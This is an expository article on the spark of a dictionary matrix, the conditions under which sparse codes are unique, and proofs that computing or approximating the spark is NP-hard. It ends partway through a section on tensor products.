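# The computational hardness of computing spark and certifying that a sparse representation is unique

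## What has to be true for a sparse representation to be unique?

A sparse representation expresses a data vector as a linear combination of a few vectors from a larger collection. The vectors in this collection, also called atoms or features, have unit length and form the columns of an n × p matrix D, called the dictionary. Here n is the dimension of the data, and p is usually larger than n. Representing a data vector b means finding a vector x of p coefficients with Dx = b. If at most k entries of x are nonzero, then x is k-sparse and is called a sparse code for b.

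Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a practical reason for using more columns than dimensions. Wavelets represent the sharp edges of an image with few terms, and sinusoids do the same for musical sounds. Real signals often mix several kinds of content, so engineers combine two such sets into one dictionary D, with twice as many columns as the data have dimensions. Dx = b then has infinitely many solutions. The goal is to find the sparsest one, which may not be unique.

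The sparsest representation of a vector may not be unique, even in a small case. Suppose n = 3 and p = 4, with columns d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector (3, 4, 0) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₄. The second representation is sparser, and no other single column can represent the vector. No single column can represent (3, 8, 0), but it equals 3d₁ + 8d₂, 4d₂ + 5d₄ and −3d₁ + 10d₄. All three representations have two nonzero entries, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

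### The spark, and the theorem that rests on it

The ambiguity comes from the relation 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₄ = 0. It means that Dh = 0 for h = (0.6, 0.8, 0, −1), so adding any multiple of h to a code x leaves Dx unchanged. The vectors that D sends to zero form its kernel, or nullspace, which here consists of the multiples of h.

The spark of D is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, or equivalently the number of nonzero entries in the sparsest nonzero vector of its kernel. In the example it is 3, because no two columns are parallel. Later authors credit the term to Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The survey *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that the word combines "sparse" and "rank". If the columns have unit length and p > n, the spark is between 2 and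 n + 1, and a dictionary with spark n + 1 is said to have full spark. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries has full spark with probability one.

Bruckstein and colleagues point out that researchers in other fields had already studied the spark under other names. Psychometricians use the Kruskal rank, which is the spark minus one, to study when a tensor decomposition is unique. In matroid theory, the abstract study of dependence, the spark is called the girth. With arithmetic over the integers modulo q, the spark gives the minimum distance of an error-correcting code.

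The central theorem is that every k-sparse code is unique if and only if spark(D) > 2k. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof of both directions.

Suppose first that spark(D) > 2k, and that two k-sparse codes x and x′ give the same data, Dx = Dx′. Then x − x′ lies in the kernel of D and has at most 2k nonzero entries. Because spark(D) > 2k, every nonzero vector in the kernel has more than 2k nonzero entries, so x = x′.

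If spark(D) ≤ 2k, the kernel of D contains a nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k and write h = u − v, where u contains one group and v contains the other with its signs reversed. Then u and v are different k-sparse vectors with Du = Dv. In the example, with k = 2, the split gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the earlier relation 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ = d₄.

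The first half of the proof also works for a single code. If x has fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries, any other solution of the same equation has more than spark(D)/2, so x is the unique sparsest solution. Bruckstein and colleagues understandably find this surprising. In combinatorial problems, one can usually check only that no small change improves a proposed solution. Here, anyone who knows the spark can prove that a solution is the sparsest by counting its nonzero entries and finding fewer than half the spark.

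### Uniqueness and recovery

The usual way to find a sparse code is l1-minimisation, which selects the solution of Dx = b whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear program, for which fast general solvers exist. Its solution may not be the sparsest code, even when the sparsest code is unique, so a guarantee that the code is unique is different from a guarantee that l1-minimisation will find it.

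l1-minimisation can miss a sparse code even when that code is unique. For example, take n = 4 and let the columns of D be the four coordinate vectors d₁ to d₄ and d₅ = (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1). Every nonzero kernel vector is a multiple of (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, −1), so the spark is 5 and every 2-sparse code is unique. The only 2-sparse code for b = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is d₅ − 0.7d₁, whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to 1.7. But b also equals 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃ + 0.1d₄, with a sum of 1.1, and l1-minimisation returns this code, which has three nonzero entries.

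The nullspace constant α_k measures this danger. It is the largest share of a kernel vector's absolute sum that its k largest entries can hold. In the five-column example, α₂ is 1.7/2.8, or about 0.61. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) state in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code if and only if α_k < 1/2. Lu describes this as requiring that no nonzero kernel vector concentrate most of its weight on any k coordinates. The criterion also implies uniqueness, because a nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries would have at least half its absolute sum in the k largest, and α_k < 1/2 rules that out.

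The restricted isometry constant δ_s is the smallest δ such that D multiplies the squared length of every s-sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. If δ_2k < 1, D cannot map the difference of two distinct k-sparse codes to zero, so k-sparse codes are unique. If δ_2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.414, l1-minimisation also recovers them. Tillmann and Pfetsch observe that uniqueness needs only the lower bound, since stretching a vector cannot map it to zero. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) relates the constant to the spark by showing that a dependent set of s or fewer columns forces δ_s to be at least 1. Unlike the spark, the constant also reflects how close columns are to being dependent. Two nearly parallel columns count as independent for the spark, even if very little noise would confuse them, but δ₂ for that pair is close to 1.

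Mutual coherence, μ, the simplest of these quantities, is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ. A code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries is therefore unique, and l1-minimisation finds it under the same condition.

In the four-column dictionary, the inner products of d₄ with d₁ and d₂ are 0.6 and 0.8, and all the constants are easy to compute by hand.

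| Condition | Guarantee for every k-sparse code | Necessary as well as sufficient? | Four-column example, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spark(D) > 2k | unique | yes | 3 > 2: holds |
| k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | unique, and l1-minimisation recovers it | no | 1 < 1.125: holds |
| δ_2k < 1 | unique | no | δ₂ = 0.8: holds |
| δ_2k < √2 − 1 | l1-minimisation recovers it | no | δ₂ = 0.8: fails |
| α_k < 1/2 | l1-minimisation recovers it | yes | α₁ = 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42: holds |

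The one failure in the last column is harmless, because α₁ already shows that l1-minimisation recovers every 1-sparse code of this dictionary. When a sufficient condition fails, the property it tests for may still hold. Only the spark and nullspace constant give exact conditions, so only their failure proves that the property does not hold.

### Three claims a verifier might want

"The representation is unique" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

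**Every k-sparse code is unique.** Whether this holds depends only on D and k, not on the data, and the spark theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it.

**This one code is unique.** Here the verifier is given a particular b and a particular x. This claim can be true even when the universal one is false. The four-column dictionary has spark 3, so 2-sparse codes are not unique in general, as (3, 8, 0) showed. But every code for b = (3, 0, 2) = 3d₁ + 2d₃ has the form (3 + 0.6t, 0.8t, 2, −t). Any nonzero t leaves at least three nonzero entries, so x = (3, 0, 2, 0) is the only 2-sparse code for this b.

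Sparse codes are often unique even when the spark condition fails. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (2016) proves that for full-spark dictionaries and sparsity levels k between n/2 and n, where the condition no longer holds, almost every k-sparse code is still the only one for its data. Two different sets of k columns span different subspaces, which intersect in a subspace of smaller dimension. A code is ambiguous only if its data fall in such an intersection. Because there are finitely many sets of columns, the ambiguous codes together have zero volume.

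Replacing d₄ in the example with (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) shows the exceptions. The spark rises to 4, which is still not more than 2k for k = 2, and 2d₁ + 2d₂ has a second 2-sparse code, 3d₄ − d₃. However, among combinations of d₁ and d₂ with both coefficients nonzero, only those with equal coefficients have a second 2-sparse code. How much this matters depends on the data, since coefficients from a continuous distribution will almost never be exactly equal, while nonzero coefficients will always be equal if the only allowed values are 0 and 1.

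**Only one dictionary fits the data.** Here the verifier has many data vectors but no independent knowledge of the dictionary D. Reordering D's columns or rescaling them, including by changing their signs, fits the data equally well if the coefficients are adjusted to match, so D can be unique only up to these changes. A dictionary that is unique in this sense is canonical for the data at the stated sparsity.

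A large spark does not by itself make a dictionary unique, because the data must also be varied enough. Suppose every data vector were a combination of d₁ and d₂. Then any two non-parallel vectors in the same plane would represent all the data with two nonzero entries each, and more data from that plane would not identify d₁ and d₂. The spark condition is not strictly needed either. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique and stable under noise. It also shows that some or all of the dictionary's columns can remain recoverable from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or the analyst overestimates its size.

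Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, ask about canonical dictionaries because they want the features they extract to be properties of the network, not artefacts of one training run. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sparse combinations of dictionary columns. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites evidence that the same sparse autoencoder can yield very different features when only the random seed changes.

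### Why refuting is easier than certifying

The rank of a matrix, the largest number of independent columns, is easy to compute by Gaussian elimination. The definition of the spark is similar, but the obvious way to compute it is to check subsets of columns for linear dependence. For a dictionary of 1000 columns, testing whether spark(D) > 20 this way would require checking every set of 20 columns, of which there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹.

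A slow method does not prove that no fast one exists, as Tillmann and Pfetsch note about similar brute-force tests. Stating that no fast method exists requires terms from complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. Computer scientists treat P as roughly the set of questions that can feasibly be answered.

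NP appears to be a larger class. It contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate, which is a short piece of evidence that lets anyone check the answer in polynomial time, however hard the evidence was to find. "Does D have a dependent set of at most s columns?" is in NP because a list of those columns is a certificate, and elimination confirms that they are dependent. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have certificates. "Is spark(D) > s?" is in coNP because the same list of columns proves that the answer is no.

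Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. If problem A translates into problem B, a fast algorithm for B also solves A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. coNP-complete problems are defined the same way, with coNP in place of NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve any of these problems on all inputs unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, though nobody has ruled it out. Computing the spark is NP-hard, but this is a statement about the worst inputs, and the spark of a particular matrix may still be easy to compute.

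It is therefore easier to verify that the spark is small than that it is large. Consider the dictionary that joins the 10,000 coordinate vectors of a 10,000-dimensional space to its 10,000 Fourier vectors, or discrete sinusoids. No two of the 20,000 columns have an inner product larger than 0.01 in absolute value. Yet a signal with a spike at every hundredth position, known as a Dirac comb, has a Fourier transform of the same shape, so 100 spikes equal a combination of 100 sinusoids. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* uses this comb to bound the spark from above. Here the bound is 200, while the largest conceivable spark is 10,001. Anyone given the list of those 200 columns can check that they are linearly dependent, which disproves the claim that all 100-sparse codes are unique.

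Some dictionaries with no short dependency have a comparably short proof of that fact, but nobody knows how to give one for every such dictionary. In this example, the coherence of 0.01 proves that the spark is at least 101, and so that all 50-sparse codes are unique, but by itself it leaves the range between 101 and 200 unresolved. Deciding whether spark(D) > s is coNP-complete, so a scheme of short proofs that covered all dictionaries would make NP and coNP the same class, and most complexity theorists expect them to differ.

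The same imbalance affects the other two claims. Finding an alternative code with no more nonzero entries refutes the claim that a given code is unique. Similarly, finding another dictionary that fits the data equally well at the same sparsity, perhaps from a second training run, refutes the claim that the first was canonical. Agreement among a hundred training runs is encouraging but doesn't certify that claim, because a different dictionary might exist and be hard to find.

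## How hard is it to compute the spark exactly?

Tillmann and Pfetsch proved in 2012 that, given a rational matrix and a number s, it is NP-complete to decide whether the matrix has a linearly dependent set of at most s columns. Knowing the spark would answer this question for every s, so computing the spark is NP-hard.

Membership in NP is the easy half of the theorem, since a list of dependent columns serves as a certificate. To prove the other half, NP-hardness, Tillmann and Pfetsch used a reduction from the clique problem, a graph problem already known to be NP-hard.

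### From cliques to dependent columns

A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A q-clique is a set of q vertices in which an edge joins every pair, so it has q(q−1)/2 edges. Deciding whether a graph contains a q-clique is a standard NP-complete problem.

The reduction turns a graph with v vertices and p edges into a matrix with p columns, one for each edge. The first v rows form the graph's vertex-edge incidence matrix, in which each column has a 1 in the rows of its edge's two endpoints and a 0 in the other vertex rows. The q(q−1)/2 − q − 1 rows below them contain powers of very large integers. The columns do not have unit length, but rescaling them would not change which sets are dependent.

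A 5-clique has ten edges, so when q = 5 the matrix has 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 added rows. The ten columns for the edges of a 5-clique have nonzero entries only in the clique's five vertex rows and the four added rows. Their rank is therefore at most nine, so they are linearly dependent.

In a wheel, five vertices form a ring and each also has an edge to a sixth vertex at the centre. The wheel also has ten edges, but it contains no 5-clique. Its edges touch six vertices, so the ten columns have nonzero entries in ten rows and need not be dependent.

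The proof must also show that the wheel's ten columns are independent, which is why the matrix needs the added rows. The vertex rows alone allow many small dependencies. For example, if four edges form a square, alternately adding and subtracting their columns gives zero in every vertex row. Each of the four added rows imposes one more linear condition on the coefficients of a dependency. In the vertex rows, the clique's ten columns have rank five, so the relations among them form a space of dimension 10 − 5 = 5, and four conditions leave at least one nonzero relation. The wheel's ten columns have rank six in the vertex rows, so their relations form a space of dimension four, which the four conditions eliminate completely if none of them is redundant.

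To guarantee this, Tillmann and Pfetsch use a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row lists the successive powers of one number. The first added row is 1, U, U², and so on, the next lists the powers of U + 1, and later rows continue the pattern. A redundant condition would make a certain determinant zero. This determinant is a polynomial in U with integer coefficients, and a classical bound by Cauchy limits the size of its roots. Tillmann and Pfetsch set U = q^(2q²p) + 1, which exceeds the bound, so the determinant cannot be zero. For the wheel, U is 5⁵⁰⁰ + 1, which has 350 digits. The reduction still runs in polynomial time because the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

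The proof must still rule out every other dependent set of ten or fewer columns. Any ten edges that do not form a 5-clique have rank at least six in the vertex rows, and the four added rows bring the total rank to ten. Any nine edges touch at least five vertices, because four vertices have at most six edges among them. Their rank in the vertex rows is at least five, so with the added rows any nine columns have rank nine. Similar counting shows that smaller sets are also independent. The spark is therefore exactly 10 if the graph has a 5-clique, and otherwise no ten columns are dependent. The general proof assumes q > 4, which does not weaken the result because checking every set of four vertices takes only polynomial time.

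The hard matrices in this proof have very large entries, so the proof does not rule out a fast algorithm for dictionaries whose entries have few digits. Tillmann and Pfetsch do rule out such an algorithm for a closely related problem, assuming P ≠ NP. They show that finding the smallest dependent set that includes a specified column is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small.

### Full spark and sums of integers

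Khachiyan proved in 1995 that one case of the problem is NP-complete, namely deciding whether a rational matrix with n rows has n dependent columns (a singular n × n submatrix). In *On the tractability of some natural packing, covering and partitioning problems*, Bernáth and Király (2014) give a simplified proof that starts from the problem of deciding whether some d integers in a list of distinct positive integers add up to a target b.

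The case d = 2 shows how the proof works. Each integer a becomes the column (1, a, a²), and the target b becomes the column (0, 1, b). For two distinct integers a and c, the difference of their columns is (0, c − a, c² − a²), which equals (c − a) times (0, 1, a + c). These two columns and the target column are therefore dependent exactly when a + c = b.

Suppose the integers are 1, 2, 4 and 9, and the target is 6. The columns for 2 and 4 differ by (0, 2, 12), which is twice the target column (0, 1, 6), so these three columns are dependent. If the target is 7 instead, no two of the integers add up to it, so the target column and any two integer columns are independent. Any three columns from distinct integers are also independent, so the matrix has full spark, which is 4.

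For larger d, the columns contain powers up to a^d, and the matrix has n = d + 1 rows. The determinant of the submatrix formed by d such columns and the target column is a product of nonzero differences times (b minus the sum of the d integers). The full matrix fails to have full spark exactly when some d of the integers add up to b.

Bernáth and Király found no published proof that this version of the sum problem is NP-complete, so they supplied one. They start from a collection of three-element sets and ask whether some of the sets cover every element exactly once. They write each set as a binary number with three ones, and the target as a binary number with all ones. If two chosen sets overlap, the addition produces a carry, and the sum has too few ones to equal the target. They also show that the problem stays NP-complete for matrices with n rows and 2n + 1 columns, so the difficulty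 does not depend on a dictionary having vastly more columns than rows.

Tillmann and Pfetsch conclude from Khachiyan's theorem that deciding whether a matrix has full spark is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short certificate, a set of n dependent columns. It is coNP-hard because a matrix has full spark exactly when the answer to Khachiyan's question is "no".

The clique reduction could not have proved this, because it produces a dependent set with as many columns as the matrix has rows only when q is one less than the number of vertices, and a clique of all but one vertex is easy to find. But Khachiyan's theorem does not cover dependent sets of fewer than n columns. These matter more for sparse codes, since uniqueness requires spark(D) > 2k and 2k is usually far below n. Adding rows of zeros to Khachiyan's matrices would make n larger than the dependent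 set, but the added dimensions would be useless. The clique reduction shows that the problem is also hard without such padding.

Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon (2011) had earlier proved in *Full Spark Frames* that testing for full spark is hard under randomised reductions. Such a reduction uses random choices and may fail, but repeating it makes the chance of error very small. Their result implies that a fast test for full spark would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP. The coNP-completeness result is stronger because it implies that a fast test would give P = NP.

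The randomised proof also shows how a test for full spark could be used to compute the spark of any matrix. Alexeev and colleagues multiply the matrix by a random matrix that compresses its n rows to s. Dependent columns stay dependent after compression. Independent columns could become dependent, but the random matrix is drawn from a range so large that, at least half the time, every independent set of s columns stays independent for every s up to n. In that case, the compressed matrix has full spark exactly when the original has spark greater than s, so testing each s in turn gives the spark.

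### How the claim came before the proof

In 1971, long before the spark had its name, Welsh called for an efficient way to find the smallest dependent set of columns of a matrix over any given field, according to Cho, Chen and Ding's *On the (co)girth of a connected matroid* (2007). After Donoho and Elad introduced the term "spark" in 2003, many authors stated that computing it was NP-hard. Tillmann and Pfetsch could find no proof or reference for this claim, although Khachiyan's theorem had by then settled the special case.

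One earlier paper credited a proof to McCormick's 1983 thesis, but Tillmann and Pfetsch found that the thesis proves a different result. Its theorem, which McCormick attributes to Larry Stockmeyer, is about transversal matroids. The elements of a transversal matroid can be thought of as job applicants, and a set of applicants is independent if they can all take different jobs for which they qualify. The problem is to find the smallest set that is not independent.

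In Stockmeyer's proof, the applicants are the edges of a graph. Each edge qualifies for the two jobs that are its endpoints and for q(q−1)/2 − q − 1 further jobs that are open to every edge. When q = 5, there are four of these open jobs, so the ten edges of a 5-clique qualify for only nine jobs in total, the same count as in the matrix proof.

Every transversal matroid can be represented by a real matrix whose columns are independent exactly when the corresponding applicants are. The entries must be chosen to avoid accidental cancellations, and Tillmann and Pfetsch knew of no deterministic way to do this. Alexeev and colleagues used random integers, which work with probability at least one half, and this is one reason their result is randomised. Tillmann and Pfetsch built an explicit matrix from powers of U, so they needed neither randomness nor transversal matroids.

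The problem of computing a code's minimum distance has a similar history. A binary linear code consists of the vectors x of zeros and ones that satisfy Hx = 0 for a binary matrix H, with arithmetic modulo 2. Its minimum distance is the smallest number of ones in a nonzero codeword, or equivalently the smallest number of columns of H that add to zero modulo 2. The abstract of *On the inherent intractability of finding good codes* (McEliece and van Tilborg, 1977) describes computing this number as NP-complete. But a year later, the same two researchers and Berlekamp presented this as a conjecture, which Vardy (1997) proved in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code*.

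Cho and colleagues, who wanted to measure redundancy in sensor networks, took Vardy's theorem as evidence that no fast algorithm exists for matrices in general. That is right for an algorithm that must work over every field, including the integers modulo 2, but it does not settle the question for real matrices, because columns that are linearly dependent modulo 2 can be independent over the real numbers.

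The columns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) are linearly dependent modulo 2, because they add up to zero, but independent over the real numbers, because their determinant is 2. An algorithm for the real spark would therefore give the wrong answer to the binary question on the matrix with these columns. Tillmann and Pfetsch add that the proof of the binary theorem cannot be extended to the rational or real numbers.

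An older result about codes extends to rational matrices, for which it is NP-complete to decide whether the kernel contains a vector with exactly s nonzero entries. This problem differs from computing the spark. Such a vector shows only that the spark is at most s, since a smaller dependent set may exist. If there is no such vector, the spark may still be below s. For example, a matrix whose only dependency is one pair of equal columns has spark 2 but no kernel vector with exactly three nonzero entries.

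### Dictionaries whose spark is easy to find

The spark is easy to compute for one family of matrices built from graphs. If we change one of the two ones in each column of a graph's incidence matrix to −1, the smallest dependent set of columns corresponds to the shortest cycle in the graph, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time. The clique reduction starts from almost the same matrix but adds rows that make the problem hard.

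Fourier matrices provide more examples. Each row of an N × N Fourier matrix is a discrete sinusoid, and engineers often build dictionaries by keeping only some of the rows. Alexeev and colleagues point out that if N is prime, every choice of rows gives full spark, by a theorem of Chebotarëv. They also prove an exact test for the case where N is a power of a prime. The matrix has full spark exactly when, for every divisor m of N, dividing the indices of the chosen rows by m gives each possible remainder equally often, to within one.

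For N = 4, rows 0 and 2 fail the test because both are even, and two columns of the resulting matrix are indeed identical. The test does not work for every N. For N = 10, rows 0, 1, 3 and 4 pass, yet columns 0, 1, 2 and 6 are dependent.

The spark can depend heavily on whether the dimension is prime. The Dirac comb limits the spark of the earlier 10,000-dimensional dictionary of coordinate and Fourier vectors to 200. Alexeev and colleagues prove that the same construction has full spark in prime dimensions. In dimension 10,007, which is prime, the spark is therefore 10,008, although the mutual coherence is almost the same.

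Such shortcuts depend on knowing how the matrix was built. The probability-one result for Gaussian matrices certifies no particular matrix.

### When the dependent set is small

For any fixed s, checking whether spark(D) > s takes polynomial time, because there are at most p^s sets of s columns to test. With 1000 columns, there are about 166 million sets of three, which a computer can check. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, which is too many to check, but verifying that 5-sparse codes are unique requires checking sets of that size.

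Whether the exponent has to grow with s is a question in parameterised complexity, which studies how running time depends on a chosen feature of the input as well as its length. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(s) · L^c, where L is the input length, f is any computable function and c does not depend on s. For example, with p = 1000 and s = 20, an algorithm that took 2^s · p² steps would need about 10¹² steps, while enumeration would examine 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets.

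A fixed-parameter algorithm for the spark probably does not exist for general rational matrices. The reduction by Tillmann and Pfetsch turns a q-clique into a dependent set of q(q−1)/2 columns, a number that depends only on q, so such an algorithm would give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding a q-clique. Finding a q-clique is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem, and *New Menger-like dualities in digraphs and applications to half-integral linkages* (2023) describes W[1]-hardness as strong evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

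The reduction cannot rule out an algorithm much faster than enumeration, such as one that takes about p^√(2s) steps. Since s = q(q−1)/2, q is roughly √(2s), so this algorithm would find q-cliques in about p^q steps, which is no improvement on trying every set of q vertices.

The binary version of the question, known as Even Set, asks whether a binary matrix has a dependent set of at most s columns, with s as the parameter. It took longer to resolve. Fomin, Golovach and colleagues (2018), in *Covering Vectors by Spaces*, still described it as a long-standing open problem. *Parameterized Intractability of Even Set and Shortest Vector Problem* (2019) then showed that it is intractable in the parameterized sense.

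The problem can also be easier when the matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. The signed incidence matrix of a graph is one example. For these matrices, Fomin and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds the smallest set of other columns whose span contains a given column, in time exponential only in the size of that set. Applying it to each column in turn gives the smallest dependent set.

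The spark is also easier to compute for binary matrices that are close to the incidence matrix of a graph. *Covering Vectors by Spaces in Perturbed Graphic Matroids and Their Duals* (2019) reports a theorem by Geelen and Kapadia that if a binary matrix differs from a graph's incidence matrix by a matrix of rank r, finding its smallest dependent set of columns is fixed-parameter tractable in r. This holds even when that set is large.

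## Is it easier to approximate the spark?

A verifier rarely needs the exact spark. Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a number e between the spark and twice the spark. The spark would then be at least e/2, so every code with fewer than e/4 nonzero entries would be unique. For a dictionary with spark 200, the verifier could certify all codes with up to 49 nonzero entries at worst and up to 99 at best. With the exact spark, it could certify all codes with up to 99.

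For some dictionaries, mutual coherence gives an estimate this good. In the 10,000-dimensional dictionary of coordinate and Fourier vectors, coherence gives a lower bound of 101 on the spark, and the Dirac comb gives an upper bound of 200. But for the same kind of dictionary in dimension 10,007, the spark is 10,008 and the coherence bound is still only about 101, which is too low by a factor of nearly 100.

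Tillmann and Pfetsch's proof that computing spark exactly is hard does not rule out a fast algorithm that is always within a factor of two. In their reduction, a graph with a 5-clique gives a matrix with spark 10. If we add one edge to the wheel, the graph has eleven edges and still no 5-clique. The matrix for this graph has eleven columns with nonzero entries in only ten rows, so its spark is 11. An estimate that could be off by 10 per cent would not separate the two cases.

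### No constant factor is within reach

Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and colleagues (2024), in *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices*, proved that approximation is hard too. Their theorem is about the sparsest nonzero vector in a subspace of p-dimensional space. Every such subspace is the kernel of a matrix with p columns, so the theorem applies to the spark. For any constant γ > 1, it is NP-hard under randomised reductions to distinguish between these two cases:

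- the subspace contains a nonzero vector with at most s nonzero entries, all equal to 1;
- every nonzero vector in the subspace has at least γs nonzero entries.

An algorithm that estimated the spark to within a factor smaller than γ could tell these cases apart. The problem is hard even though the dependency in the first case has the simplest possible form, in which some set of at most s columns of the matrix adds up to zero.

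The theorem also applies to matrices whose integer entries grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the difficulty does not come from enormous numbers. The clique reduction did not rule out that explanation, because its matrices have entries with hundreds of digits.

Stronger assumptions rule out larger factors. In the table, m is the length of the input to a problem in NP.

| Assumption: some problem in NP has no randomised algorithm that runs in | Factor that no polynomial-time algorithm can then achieve |
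|---|---|
| polynomial time | any constant |
| quasipolynomial time, which is 2^((log m)^c) for a constant c | 2^((log p)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0 |
| time 2^(m^δ), for some δ > 0 | p^(a/log log p), for some fixed a > 0 |

The last two factors grow faster than any power of log p but more slowly than any fixed power of p, and complexity theorists call such factors almost polynomial.

The third assumption resembles the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted that hypothesis, but *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, from the technology site Enter.co, reported that no independent expert had yet validated the proof. A refutation would not by itself undermine the table, because a subexponential algorithm, such as one that takes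 2^(m/log m) steps, can still be slower than 2^(m^δ) for every δ below 1.

The theorem limits short proofs as well as fast algorithms. If every dictionary with spark at least 2s had a short, easily checked proof that its spark was greater than s, then the reduction would give every true "no" answer to an NP question a short proof that could be checked using random bits. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

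The best algorithm that Bhattiprolu and colleagues cite, published by Berman and Karpinski in 2001, has an approximation factor of O(p/log p). This is a very weak guarantee. The spark always lies between 2 and n + 1, so always answering n + 1 is off by a factor of at most (n + 1)/2. For a dictionary with n = 1000 dimensions and p = 100,000 columns, that factor is about 500, while p/log p is at least 6000. Unless the constant in the O(p/log p) bound is small, the algorithm's guarantee is weaker than that of the trivial answer.

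### From equations to sparse vectors

The hardness proof starts from systems of quadratic equations, which can describe logic circuits. The equation x² = x restricts x to 0 or 1, and w = xy makes w the output of an AND gate with inputs x and y. Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output "true" is NP-complete, so it is NP-hard to distinguish systems with a solution in zeros and ones from systems with no real solution.

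If we replace each product x_i x_j with a separate unknown X_ij, the quadratic equations become linear equations about a matrix X. Any solution x of the original system gives a solution X in which every row is a multiple of x, so X has rank one. But the linear system may have solutions of higher rank. For example, no x satisfies x₁² = 1, x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0, because the first two equations make the product 1 or −1. But the identity matrix, which has rank two, satisfies the linear versions X₁₁ = 1, X₂₂ = 1 and X₁₂ = 0.

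The reduction works only if these spurious solutions have more nonzero entries than the genuine ones, but at this stage they can have fewer. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has two nonzero entries, while the rank-one matrix for x = (1, 1) has four.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues reverse this by encoding x as a much longer vector y from a special subspace C. They then look for a matrix Y whose rows and columns all lie in C. The subspace C is the kernel of a random sign matrix R, whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. If R has suitable dimensions, there is a number d for which C very probably has three properties, up to small relative errors:

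- Every nonzero vector in C has at least d nonzero entries.
- C contains so many vectors with about d ones and otherwise zeros that a single linear map T, also drawn at random, turns some of them into every possible x.
- Any two linearly independent vectors in C have nonzero entries in at least 2d positions between them. Two vectors with about d nonzero entries each therefore barely overlap.

A genuine solution gives the matrix Y with entries y_i y_j, which has about d² nonzero entries. A spurious solution has rank two or more, so it has two independent columns, both in C. Together these columns have nonzero entries in at least 2d rows. Each of those rows is a nonzero vector in C and so has at least d nonzero entries, which gives the matrix at least 2d². If d is 1000, genuine solutions have about one million nonzero entries and spurious ones have about two million or more.

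A kernel is the solution set of equations whose right-hand sides are all zero, but some of the quadratic equations have nonzero right-hand sides. The reduction therefore multiplies each right-hand side by an extra unknown z and sets z equal to a fixed multiple of the sum of Y's diagonal entries. If Y has rank one and entries y_i y_j, then z is positive, and dividing Ty by √z gives a real solution of the original equations. So if the final subspace contains a sparse vector, the original system has a solution.

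### Why two kernel vectors barely overlap

A counting argument explains the third property for vectors of zeros and ones. The product of a row of R and a vector with d ones is a sum of d random signs, which is zero with probability of order 1/√d. If two such vectors have no ones in common, their sums are independent, so both sums are zero with probability of order 1/d.

The number of rows in R is chosen to balance the probability that R sends a given vector with d ones to zero against the number of ways to place d ones. For a pair of vectors, the probability is squared, so pairs start to appear in the kernel only when the number of possible placements is also roughly squared, which requires about 2d positions. Two different vectors that overlapped almost completely would have a very sparse difference, and the kernel of R very probably contains no such vector.

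For vectors with arbitrary real entries, the proof uses a theorem by Rudelson and Vershynin that bounds how often randomly signed sums come close to zero.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues remark that Gaussian matrices would not work here. A Gaussian matrix with h rows has full spark, so its sparsest nonzero kernel vectors have h + 1 nonzero entries. But any h + 2 of its columns satisfy two independent linear relations, so two independent kernel vectors can have their nonzero entries in nearly all the same positions.

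### Widening the gap

The gap between genuine and spurious solutions is now nearly a factor of two. Bhattiprolu and colleagues widen it with tensor products. The tensor product of a subspace V with itself consists of the p × p matrices whose rows and columns all lie in V.

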